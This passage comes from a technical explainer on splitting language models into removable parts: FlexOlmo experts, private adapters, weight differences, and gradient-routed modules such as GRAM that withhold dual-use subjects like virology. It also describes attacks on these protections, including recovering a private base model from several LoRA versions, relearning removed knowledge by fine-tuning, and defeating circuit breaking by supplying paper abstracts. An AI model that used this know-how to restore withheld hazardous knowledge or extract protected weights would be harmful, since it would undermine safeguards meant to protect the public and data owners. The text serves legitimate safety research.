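A weakness of this router is that each owner's vector was trained against only the public one. The maths and news vectors were never trained together, so the router might send too many tokens to either expert when they are combined. Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting a small amount from every private expert's score, so that it must exceed the public expert's score by a margin. They can also tune the finished router on public documents that resemble the private ones. Each owner finds these documents with a small classifier trained on its private data, so an owner who wants the strictest separation should skip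 this step. Skipping it in the full model lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

### What the experts add

The table compares the public model with the full FlexOlmo. Each score is out of 100.

| Test | Public model alone | With all the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
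| Average of all eleven test groups | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 41%, but the averages in its results table imply about 24%. The gain is large either way, and most of it comes from mathematics, programming and poetry. Withholding the maths expert would remove most of the model's mathematical ability. A newspaper that withheld the news expert would have less bargaining power, because the public model already writes news nearly as well. When Shi and colleagues removed that expert, news writing got worse and other tasks barely changed.

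Keeping the data separate reduces performance fairly little. The four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

No owner of closed data took part in these tests. Shi and colleagues used stand-ins, such as news stories filtered from a public web crawl. In practice, a public crawl will contain copies of many newspaper articles, and leaving out the newspaper's expert does nothing about those copies.

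The guarantee also covers only the data, not the skill, so another organisation with its own mathematics texts could train a maths expert on the same public model. Ai2's public training run processed a trillion tokens in three days on 512 H100 graphics processors. At that rate, 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 processor-hours, or somewhat more because two experts run during training. A company or university could easily manage that, so withholding an expert does little to prevent misuse if similar data is available elsewhere.

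Whoever runs the model controls the opt-out. Ai2 put FlexOlmo on Hugging Face, and a user who has downloaded an expert can keep using it after its owner opts out. An owner could instead keep the expert on its own server, but the model may use that expert in any of its 32 layers, so generating one token could take 32 exchanges over the internet. Hosting the entire model and selling access would be much more practical for the owner, since the rest of the model is public.

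The separation is harder to maintain when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the method to this later training and found that freezing the shared layers made the experts much worse. They argue that this happens because a chatbot has to learn new behaviour as well as new knowledge, and learning new behaviour changes the attention blocks. They therefore unfroze the embeddings and output layer for training on example conversations, and all the shared weights for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. They then averaged the shared weights from the separate runs.

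The method works well for its purpose of letting a developer upgrade one skill without retraining the rest. Adding experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety raised the mathematics score from 23.6 to 56.2 and the programming score from 11.8 to 49.9, though the general chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. But every expert's training data affects weights that stay in the model after the expert is removed. A newspaper that insists on being able to withdraw its data completely would have to allow only the first kind of training.

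### How much of its data an expert gives away

An owner who hands over an expert also needs to know whether others can extract the original documents from it. Shi and colleagues tested this with the mathematics data. The mathematics expert had been trained on that data three times, which made memorisation more likely.

The extraction test used 10,000 documents. The model received the first 32 tokens of each and generated the next 256 tokens ten times. A document counted as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. To check that the test could detect memorisation, it was also run on a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, which reproduced 60% of the documents.

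The public model, which had not trained on the maths data, reproduced 0.1% of the documents (about 10), probably because some openings have only one natural continuation. FlexOlmo with the maths expert reproduced 0.7% (about 70), and an ordinary model trained on the same data reproduced 1.6% (about 160).

A textbook publisher could probably accept a leak of that size, but for a hospital, 70 patient records out of 10,000 would be a serious breach. The FlexOlmo figure may also understate the leak from an expert that anyone can download, because the other experts probably dilute what the maths expert has memorised, and an attacker with the files can switch them off. The 1.6% figure seems a safer guide, though an attacker who made more than ten attempts per document would presumably extract more.

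For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one document. They did not train an expert this way, so how much it would reduce performance is unknown. The other option is to withhold the expert and let people see only its answers, which prevents an attacker from isolating it.

### Removing experts from an ordinary model

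Many of the largest open models are already mixtures of experts, but their routers seldom sort text by subject. A router learns to send each token wherever that improves the next prediction, and training doesn't reward it for keeping a subject together. If a model did have a few experts for virology, the developer could publish it without those experts and would need no special training method.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives two reasons why a router might spread a subject across several experts. The first is interference. An expert can hold two skills more easily if it rarely needs both at once, so French grammar and organic chemistry may share an expert more easily than two branches of chemistry. The second is load balancing. Developers penalise the router for overusing some experts, because otherwise it tends to rely on a few and leave the rest untrained. If a training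 batch contains mostly medical text, the penalty pushes medical tokens towards every expert. This effect should be weaker with large batches, which contain many subjects.

The researchers tested their account on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. For each expert in one late layer, they found the 20 features of the text that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it handled a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were picked at random. The average for real experts was 11.3. Experts therefore have some theme, but it is too broad for a developer to label one "virology" and remove it.

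In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that an ordinary model chose for them. The groups matched categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in late layers mostly do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Specialization by subject does appear in individual neurons, the units inside each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for different kinds of text. In the open model OLMoE, the neurons for two different subjects overlapped by about 24%. Counting only tokens that occur in every subject raised the overlap to 48%, so vocabulary explains part of the difference, but much of it remains. The subject-specific neurons are inside experts that serve several subjects,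 so a developer who wanted to withhold one subject would have to remove neurons from many experts, and the damage to other subjects would be hard to predict.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a handful of experts that a model depends on whatever the subject. Deleting three of them from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity on encyclopedia text to 59.86, compared with 8.71 when three other experts were deleted. Withholding these critical experts would severely degrade the public model, but they are such a small part of it that someone with all the other weights could probably train replacements.

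Even the less critical experts are not interchangeable. *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) reports that deleting the experts that seem least useful on one general collection of text often produces a model that fails badly in other fields. Deleting experts can therefore destroy a specialised ability by accident, but this does not show that engineers can choose which ability to remove.

EMO changes the training so that experts specialize by subject. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so the router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, then selects each token's experts from that pool. This requires no document labels. The pool's size varies at random during training. The load-balancing penalty applies across many documents at once so that it doesn't break up the pools. In the trained model, tokens fall into groups such as health, US politics and film reviews.

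The main test was whether a user could keep only the experts needed for one subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about one percentage point on exam questions in that subject, while an ordinary model lost about ten. With an eighth, EMO lost about three points and the ordinary model about fifteen. The full EMO model performed about as well as the full ordinary model on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4), but slightly worse on school mathematics (12.0 against 13.9).

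This is promising for people who want a smaller model, but withholding biology requires testing what the model can do without its biology experts. Even if a quarter of the experts are sufficient for biology, the other three quarters might still answer most biology questions. EMO also has an expert that is always active and attention blocks that learned from all the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off biomedical experts where there is a risk of misuse, but they did not test how much biology knowledge the model would keep or how quickly fine-tuning would restore what it lost.

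### A public base and a private adapter

Dividing ownership takes less compute with adapters than with experts. One party publishes a base model, and another trains an adapter on private data and keeps the adapter private. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan et al., 2024) uses this arrangement to control which employees of an organisation can draw on which documents.

AdapterSwap gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and someone in the finance office both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist may see patient records and the finance office may see payroll and supply costs, so the two should get answers based on different data. The method trains a separate adapter on each group of documents. When a user asks a question, a small retrieval model ranks the adapters by how closely their documents resemble it. The system discards any adapters the user isn't allowed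 to access and runs the base model with the highest-ranked one left.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on four open base models of about seven billion parameters, using pages from 21 websites and one adapter per site. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. For Mistral-7B, perplexity was 1.9 when the user had access to every adapter and 28.2 when the user did not have access to the adapter for that site. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 2.4 and 15.2.

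The gap probably overstates how much restricted users lose. A user without access got the next-best adapter, which was trained on another website and may have made worse predictions than the base model with no adapter. The test also measured memory of particular pages, not whether a restricted user could answer questions about the same subject.

The retrieval model picked the right adapter 69% to 81% of the time. The right one was nearly always among its top three choices, but combining adapters worked badly. With Gemma-7B, using the top two together raised perplexity from 3.1 to 588. A hospital would therefore have trouble with questions that draw on two departments' records.

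Deleting a document is relatively easy, because the organisation only has to retrain the adapter trained on it. Fleshman and colleagues report a saving of up to 80 times over fine-tuning on the whole collection again. After they deleted documents and retrained, Llama-2's perplexity on those documents rose from 1.8 to 11.9.

A perplexity below 2 means that the adapters had nearly memorised their training pages after ten passes. An organisation should therefore guard an adapter as carefully as the documents it was trained on. The access rules work only while the adapters stay on a server that enforces the rules, since an employee who copies an adapter can attach it to the public base model elsewhere. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, add that securely distributing such files becomes impractical as models grow and access levels multiply. They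 also object that withholding parameters defeats the purpose of publishing weights.

A withheld adapter can protect private documents and a company's way of doing a task, but not what the public base model already knows. It is also easy to replace. Fleshman and colleagues trained each of their adapters on a single graphics processor, and a rival with similar documents could do the same. If the owner sells access to the adapted model, the rival could also train an adapter on that model's answers. The arrangement looks even weaker for dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues found that adapters separated subjects much less cleanly than built-in modules when only part of the training data had labels.

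### A private base and a published difference

A base model can also be restricted while a fine-tuned version of it is public. The best-known cases date from 2023. In February of that year, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, under a licence that did not let them pass the weights on. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Another academic group made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Both groups wanted to share their work, but publishing the fine-tuned models would also have meant passing on most of LLaMA.

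They published weight differences instead. If W is a matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the published file contains

D = W′ − W

The Vicuna release was a file of the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. Anyone with LLaMA could add the two to get Vicuna, but the file could not run on its own. Fine-tuning had changed all the weights, so the file was as large as the model itself. Vicuna was released this way to meet licence terms, not to save space.

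The method dealt sensibly with the ownership problem, since the groups gave away only their own contribution and left Meta to decide who could have the rest. It was a weak barrier to use, because LLaMA's weights had leaked onto BitTorrent about a week after Meta announced the models. It also depended on nobody posting the finished weights, W′, because anyone who also has D can subtract it from W′ and recover Meta's original weights exactly.

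### Recovering a private base from its versions

A developer might avoid publishing any difference and release only finished models. Suppose a company keeps a valuable image generator private, makes a LoRA adapter for each of several drawing styles, merges each adapter into the base, and publishes the results. Each published matrix is then

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the private base and Mᵢ is the adapter's effect. A single version gives no obvious way to tell the two apart. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several versions together can reveal W.

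The attack relies on the fact that each Mᵢ has low rank, meaning that it combines only a few simple patterns. A matrix of rank one, the simplest case, is a single column multiplied by a single row. The attacker looks for one shared matrix W and a set of low-rank matrices Mᵢ that together explain all the published versions, by making

Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖²

as small as possible.

Suppose the base is a three-by-three matrix with 5, 4 and 6 on its diagonal. Three rank-one adapters each add 3 to a different diagonal entry, producing three versions of the matrix with the same other six entries. The attacker sees only these three versions.

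| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Version 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Version 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| First guess (the average) | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| After one round | 5.33 | 4.33 | 6.33 |
| After two rounds | 5.11 | 4.11 | 6.11 |
| True base | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The attacker starts with the average of the three versions, which is too high by 1 everywhere on the diagonal. Subtracting this average from version 1 leaves 2, −1 and −1. Because the adapter has rank one, the attacker keeps only the strongest pattern, the 2 in the first position, as an estimate of the adapter. Subtracting that estimate from version 1 leaves 6, 4 and 6. The same steps turn version 2 into 5, 5 and 6, and version 3 into 5, 4 and 7. The average of these three results is the new guess. Its error is a third, down from 1, and each later round divides the error by three again.

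In this example, a reader could find the base by taking the number that appears twice in each column. Real adapters change nearly every entry of a matrix, so no number repeats. The calculation still works because a singular value decomposition can pick out the strongest patterns even when they are spread across the whole matrix.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion's original weights almost exactly from five fine-tuned versions, using adapters that hobbyists had posted on a public site. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used eight or twelve versions, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. The attack requires no training data and doesn't involve running the model. It took under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

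The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks beforehand. Subtracting one version from another cancels the base and leaves only the difference between the two adapters, whose rank is at most the sum of the adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues compared every pair of versions and found the right ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. The subtraction also shows when a version was made from a different base, because the result then has full rank.

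The attack requires several versions of the same base model, all made with low-rank adapters. It would not have worked on Alpaca or Vicuna, whose makers changed all the weights without a low-rank constraint, and Horwitz and colleagues did not solve that harder case. They tested the attack on base models that were already public so they could check the results. In early 2024, they knew of no major developer that had released a family of models vulnerable to it.

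They also knew of no defence, but a developer that has not yet published can take simple precautions. It could release only one version, or fine-tune all the weights for each version. It could also fine-tune the whole base once in private and build every adapter on the result. The attack should then recover only the altered base.

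## Dual-use knowledge trained into removable modules

FlexOlmo separates data by owner, so that an owner can withdraw it. A developer who wants to prevent misuse has to separate knowledge by subject instead. Virology is the usual example of "dual-use" knowledge, because it can help people design vaccines or make pathogens more dangerous. The developer wants to give most users a model without advanced virology, and give vetted laboratories the same model with it included.

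Filtering virology papers out of the training data keeps a model from learning what they contain. But a laboratory that needs this knowledge must then have a version from a second training run, and covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take sixteen runs. Unlearning, which removes knowledge after training, takes much less computation, but attackers can easily reverse it. Research that began in 2024 aims to match the result of filtering with a single training run, by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns.

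### Gradient routing

Ordinary training spreads knowledge across the whole network. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight needed to improve the model's predictions on that text. It then adjusts every weight slightly, so training on a virology paper changes weights throughout the network.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. When the model trains on a virology paper, the entire network still helps to predict the text, but only the chosen part learns from it. To remove a subject, the developer adds spare neurons to the model, routes the subject's gradients to them during training, and deletes them afterward.

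The first test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total, stood in for dangerous material. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more knowledge of the subject than filtering did.

This is surprising, because the unlabelled stories trained the whole network under both methods. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to an effect they call absorption. Once the labelled stories have taught the spare neurons about woodland, those neurons also help to predict unlabelled woodland stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In a separate experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal vectors, but Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became strongly associated with that position.

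In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers related to bioweapons and by 1.94 on general web text. The rest of the model had evidently come to depend on neurons that were meant to be removable. A short round of training on general text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on papers of that kind and 0.03 above it on general text.

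### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this dependence by training the model to work without its removable part. For text labelled harmless, they switch off the removable weights, so the other weights must predict it alone. For text labelled dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the removable weights change. They train all the weights as usual on text with no confident label.

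Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed backwards through the network, which altered the updates to other weights and still let some dangerous text influence the general weights. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally and then set those for the general weights to zero.

To measure how much knowledge still leaks into the general weights, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The general weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

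In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) had argued that training does not push a model to store dangerous knowledge a second time if it can always draw on the dedicated part. A commenter doubted this because gradients flow back through the dedicated weights into earlier layers, and estimated about a 63% chance that the rest of the network would still learn a significant amount. The Spanish test favours Nardo's view, but two languages are much easier to separate than virology and medicine.

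Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology confined to a removable part made up of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model predicted biology worse than either filtered model, and it predicted the neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered one. Masking made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient.

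### How GRAM works

Both methods had mainly been used to remove one subject. Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off independently. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

Each layer combines the core MLP with a smaller MLP, or module, for each sensitive subject. If *h*ᵢₙ is the vector entering this part of the layer, the output is

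*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*ᵢ are the modules, and each *m*ᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In a model with modules for virology (*E*₂) and cybersecurity (*E*₃), a virology laboratory would get *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ), and the public would get *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) alone. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router. The label on the text selects the module during training, and the developer selects it afterwards.

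The label also determines which weights each batch updates. The "shared weights" are all the weights outside the modules, including the core, the attention blocks and the embeddings.

| Text in the batch | Parts that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Shared weights, sometimes with one random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology | Shared weights and the virology module | The module every time, the shared weights some of the time |
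| Unlabelled | Shared weights and all modules | Everything |

Turning on a randomly chosen module for some general batches teaches the model to handle ordinary text equally well whichever modules are on. Letting the shared weights learn from some virology batches improves the model overall but separates the virology knowledge less completely.

A developer can remove a subject by setting its *m*ᵢ to 0 or, before publication, by deleting the module's weights from the file. The developer can also choose a value between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised a module's setting from 0 to 1, the model steadily improved on that subject, and its performance on general text stayed the same.

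### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how much knowledge of a subject a model lacks by converting its loss into a "compute ratio". This ratio expresses the model's performance as a fraction of an ordinary model's training compute. Loss alone is hard to interpret because a small reduction late in training can take as much computing as a large one early on.

They first train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit a curve to these measurements, then find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss as the model under test:

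compute ratio = (step at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss) / (step at which it reached its own final loss)

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology papers after *s* steps is 10 × *s*^(−0.12), and it trains for 24,000 steps, ending with a loss of 2.98. A GRAM model with the virology module off has a loss of 3.24 on the same papers. The ordinary model reached 3.24 at step 12,000, so the compute ratio is 12,000 / 24,000 = 0.5. A loss of 3.52 would give a ratio of 0.25.

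A ratio of 0.5 can reflect the loss of much more than half of the model's virology knowledge, because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model that has never read one can predict fairly well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed the unrelated words from their medical test set and found much larger effects. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained with individual medical tokens filtered out, performed like an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering out whole documents reduced the equivalent computing only about thirtyfold. These experiments differ too much from GRAM for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a ratio of 0.6 on complete papers can hide a large loss of specialist knowledge.

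### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They trained a 26-million-parameter model with a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one on the 44 general topics alone and four on those topics plus one of the special topics each. They also tested adapters on a filtered base model, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject.

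The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

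GRAM scored within 0.02 of filtering in every column and needed one training run instead of five. MaxEnt removed less knowledge, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it removed. The adapters appear to remove the most, but part of their low score reflects a weaker base model, which was also worse at general stories.

Given a story opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise outside, the GRAM model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

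Strict separation also weakened the general model on these stories. When the shared weights never learned from the special topics, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When they always did, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. A developer who keeps the whole model on its own servers can accept less strict separation, while one who plans to publish the shared weights has more reason to accept the weaker general model.

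### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four special subjects contributed about 40 million tokens each: virology papers, papers on computer security and networks, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues included Lisp, which isn't dangerous, to represent specialised code such as a company's private codebase, so that module is a test of protecting ownership. Each module had 49 million weights.

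GRAM used a fifth of the training compute that filtering did, and its results were roughly the same on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. With the virology module on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98, so a vetted laboratory would lose almost nothing.

Adapters did about as well in this test. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text alone, then trained one adapter for each subject. This method is simpler, and the base model never learns from the sensitive papers, while GRAM's shared weights learned from about half of the sensitive batches in this experiment. That is an advantage when publishing weights, though their comparison doesn't show it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns virology, which simplifies the method used in the main experiment.

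When Roland and colleagues switched on all four subjects at once, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, but adding the adapters together made the model worse at every subject. A host serving a biosecurity team that needs both virology and cybersecurity would therefore do better with GRAM. This advantage doesn't matter to a developer who publishes only the general part. It seems to come from the training procedure rather than the shape of the modules, because a 100-million-parameter version of GRAM with adapters in place of the small MLPs performed much the same.

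### Half the labels missing

The stronger case for GRAM comes from an experiment in which Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data. They used a 400-million-parameter model and smaller modules. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, while GRAM ran them through all the modules and updated every weight.

With all the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Absorption probably explains this difference, since the virology module had already learned from labelled papers and could take up much of the information in the unlabelled ones. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

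This matters because nobody has perfect labels for a web crawl. Shilov and colleagues note that when one classifier for hazardous biology was set to catch 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter that strict removes a lot of harmless biology, while a looser one lets more dangerous text through.

But the labels in this test were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as a laboratory method described in unusual terms or a virology discussion in a forum about farming. A module trained on journal papers might absorb these less well. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors like these as an open question. An easy way to test this would be to hide the labels on every document from one source, or on every paper about one family of viruses, instead of hiding half the labels at random.

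### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while general performance stayed near that of the ordinary model.

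Their explanation is that a small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which general text can teach it just as well. A large model has already learned that and spends more of its training on specialist facts, which a model without the module cannot get. This is encouraging, although they could run each method only once at the two largest sizes.

The ratio, however, compares each model with an ordinary model of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Someone who wants to misuse a model cares about its absolute ability. If a large model without its virology module is better at virology than a small model with one, publishing the large model could still increase the risk, however low its ratio.

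### After the general part is public

GRAM was designed mainly for hosted models. The developer keeps every module on its own servers and switches on only those each user is allowed to use. Deciding who qualifies is a separate problem. A user who gets past the model's refusals still cannot use a module that is off, because the model runs without that module's weights. The results on switching, partial settings and combinations of subjects all concern hosted use.

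Roland and colleagues also suggest deleting the modules and publishing the rest of the model. The developer could then keep selling the full version to approved customers. However, an attacker wouldn't need to recover the virology module's weights, because they could train the published model to relearn virology, with or without adding a new module for that knowledge.

The relearning test is the evidence most relevant to publication. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject (512 sequences of 1,024 tokens) for up to 200 passes and recorded the best result. In the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and adapters did. MaxEnt failed again, and the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost.

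Half a million tokens is only about 1.3% of the 40 million that the ordinary model had for each subject. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a public repository, so a real attacker could download the rest. One pass over 40 million tokens with a model of this size would take very roughly ten minutes on a single H100 graphics processor. One pass might not restore all the knowledge, since knowledge added late may not work as well as knowledge learned during the main training, but the attacker could repeat it many times for a few dollars.

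The fixed budget also makes the larger models look more resistant to attack. They recovered less in relative terms, but the attacker also had a much smaller share of the original data on a subject. Half a million tokens was about a fifth of that data for the 50-million-parameter model and about a five-hundredth for the 5-billion-parameter model. Increasing the attacker's data along with model size would show how much of the improvement is real.

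Shilov and colleagues had an attacker train each model on biology text until it was as good at biology as a model trained on all the data. The unlearned model needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models 92 million each. That last figure is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data. It is close to the best any method of this kind can do, because the model is learning the subject almost from the beginning. Training a model of 254 million parameters on 92 million tokens still takes very little computing.

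*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest attack on larger filtered models. The team filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as the unlearning-style defences they tested could withstand. Filtering did not reduce general ability. These results concern filtering, and nobody has subjected a GRAM model to an attack of that length.

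O'Brien and colleagues accept that attackers are more likely to be limited by a shortage of good data than by computing power, and note that the benchmark and datasets behind their biology test cost more than $200,000 to make. A shortage of data is a plausible obstacle for unpublished laboratory know-how, but less so for a subject whose textbooks and papers are online.

Filtering training data may provide no lasting protection against an attacker who has all the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter protein model trained without viral sequences. The model was clearly worse than an unfiltered one at predicting laboratory measurements of viral proteins, but training it on the withheld sequences removed any measurable gap. Viral protein sequences are available in public databases, so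 a developer could not rely on attackers lacking them.

Doing only as well as filtering may also be too modest a goal. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during the main training makes it much harder to relearn than filtering does. In tests on medicine, suppression hardly changed general loss but damaged medical ability beyond the documents it targeted. That damage may be acceptable in a model its developer intends to publish, but the suppressed model would be a poor basis for a hosted model that must also serve doctors.

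### Entangled knowledge

All these methods depend on being able to separate the dangerous part of a subject from the useful part. Cloud and colleagues observe that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. A developer who removes only weapons-related papers may therefore leave enough to make one, but removing all of biology makes the model much less useful. Gradient routing may allow a better compromise than filtering, but Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability can unavoidably harm another.

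In a small-scale experiment with Wikipedia articles, filtering out biology also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although it was trained on every article in those categories.

Cybersecurity knowledge is probably harder to remove this way than virology. Roland and colleagues' module learned from academic papers on security, networks, cryptography and operating systems. Someone looking for a flaw in a program mainly needs to understand code, which the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary software. Removing the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers. It might make very little difference to the model's ability to find bugs, but the experiments measured only prediction. Testing the larger models on a set of known software flaws, with the module on and off, would help settle this.

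O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make a model resist attempts to elicit toxicity. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies in behaviour, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

How much overlap is acceptable also depends on the aim. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give every source its own small set of neurons, drawn from a common pool, alongside neurons that all sources share. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and could switch off the neurons for any one article. Doing so removed most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that other articles repeated. This suits a publisher who withdraws an article, since nobody owns a fact that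 appears elsewhere, but if two papers describe a dangerous procedure, removing one would leave the procedure in the model.

### Facts from outside the model

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, or let the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each answerable from the abstract of one scientific paper. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract. They then added "circuit breaking", which is further training that scrambles the model's internal vectors when a forbidden subject comes up. This stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness, and GRAM very likely has it too.

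On LessWrong, a reader of the announcement by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would stay useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because the developer of a closed model can watch for prompts containing large amounts of virology, and an attacker who has to supply that knowledge each time is worse off than one whose model already has it.

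The first half of that reply applies only to a hosted model. The second half applies to both, but how much it matters depends on the task. A model may need millions of tokens of explanation to cover a whole field, but only a single abstract to answer one question. Withholding the module seems most useful against a novice who doesn't know which paper to look for. It offers less protection as models get better at searching and reasoning, because they can then find the paper themselves.

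Continual learning would be even harder for a publisher to manage. A host could route new virology knowledge to the virology module or refuse to store it. Once a model is published, users decide what it learns, and a model that updates itself from everything it reads might relearn a removed subject even if no one tries to make it do so.

### Post-training and scale

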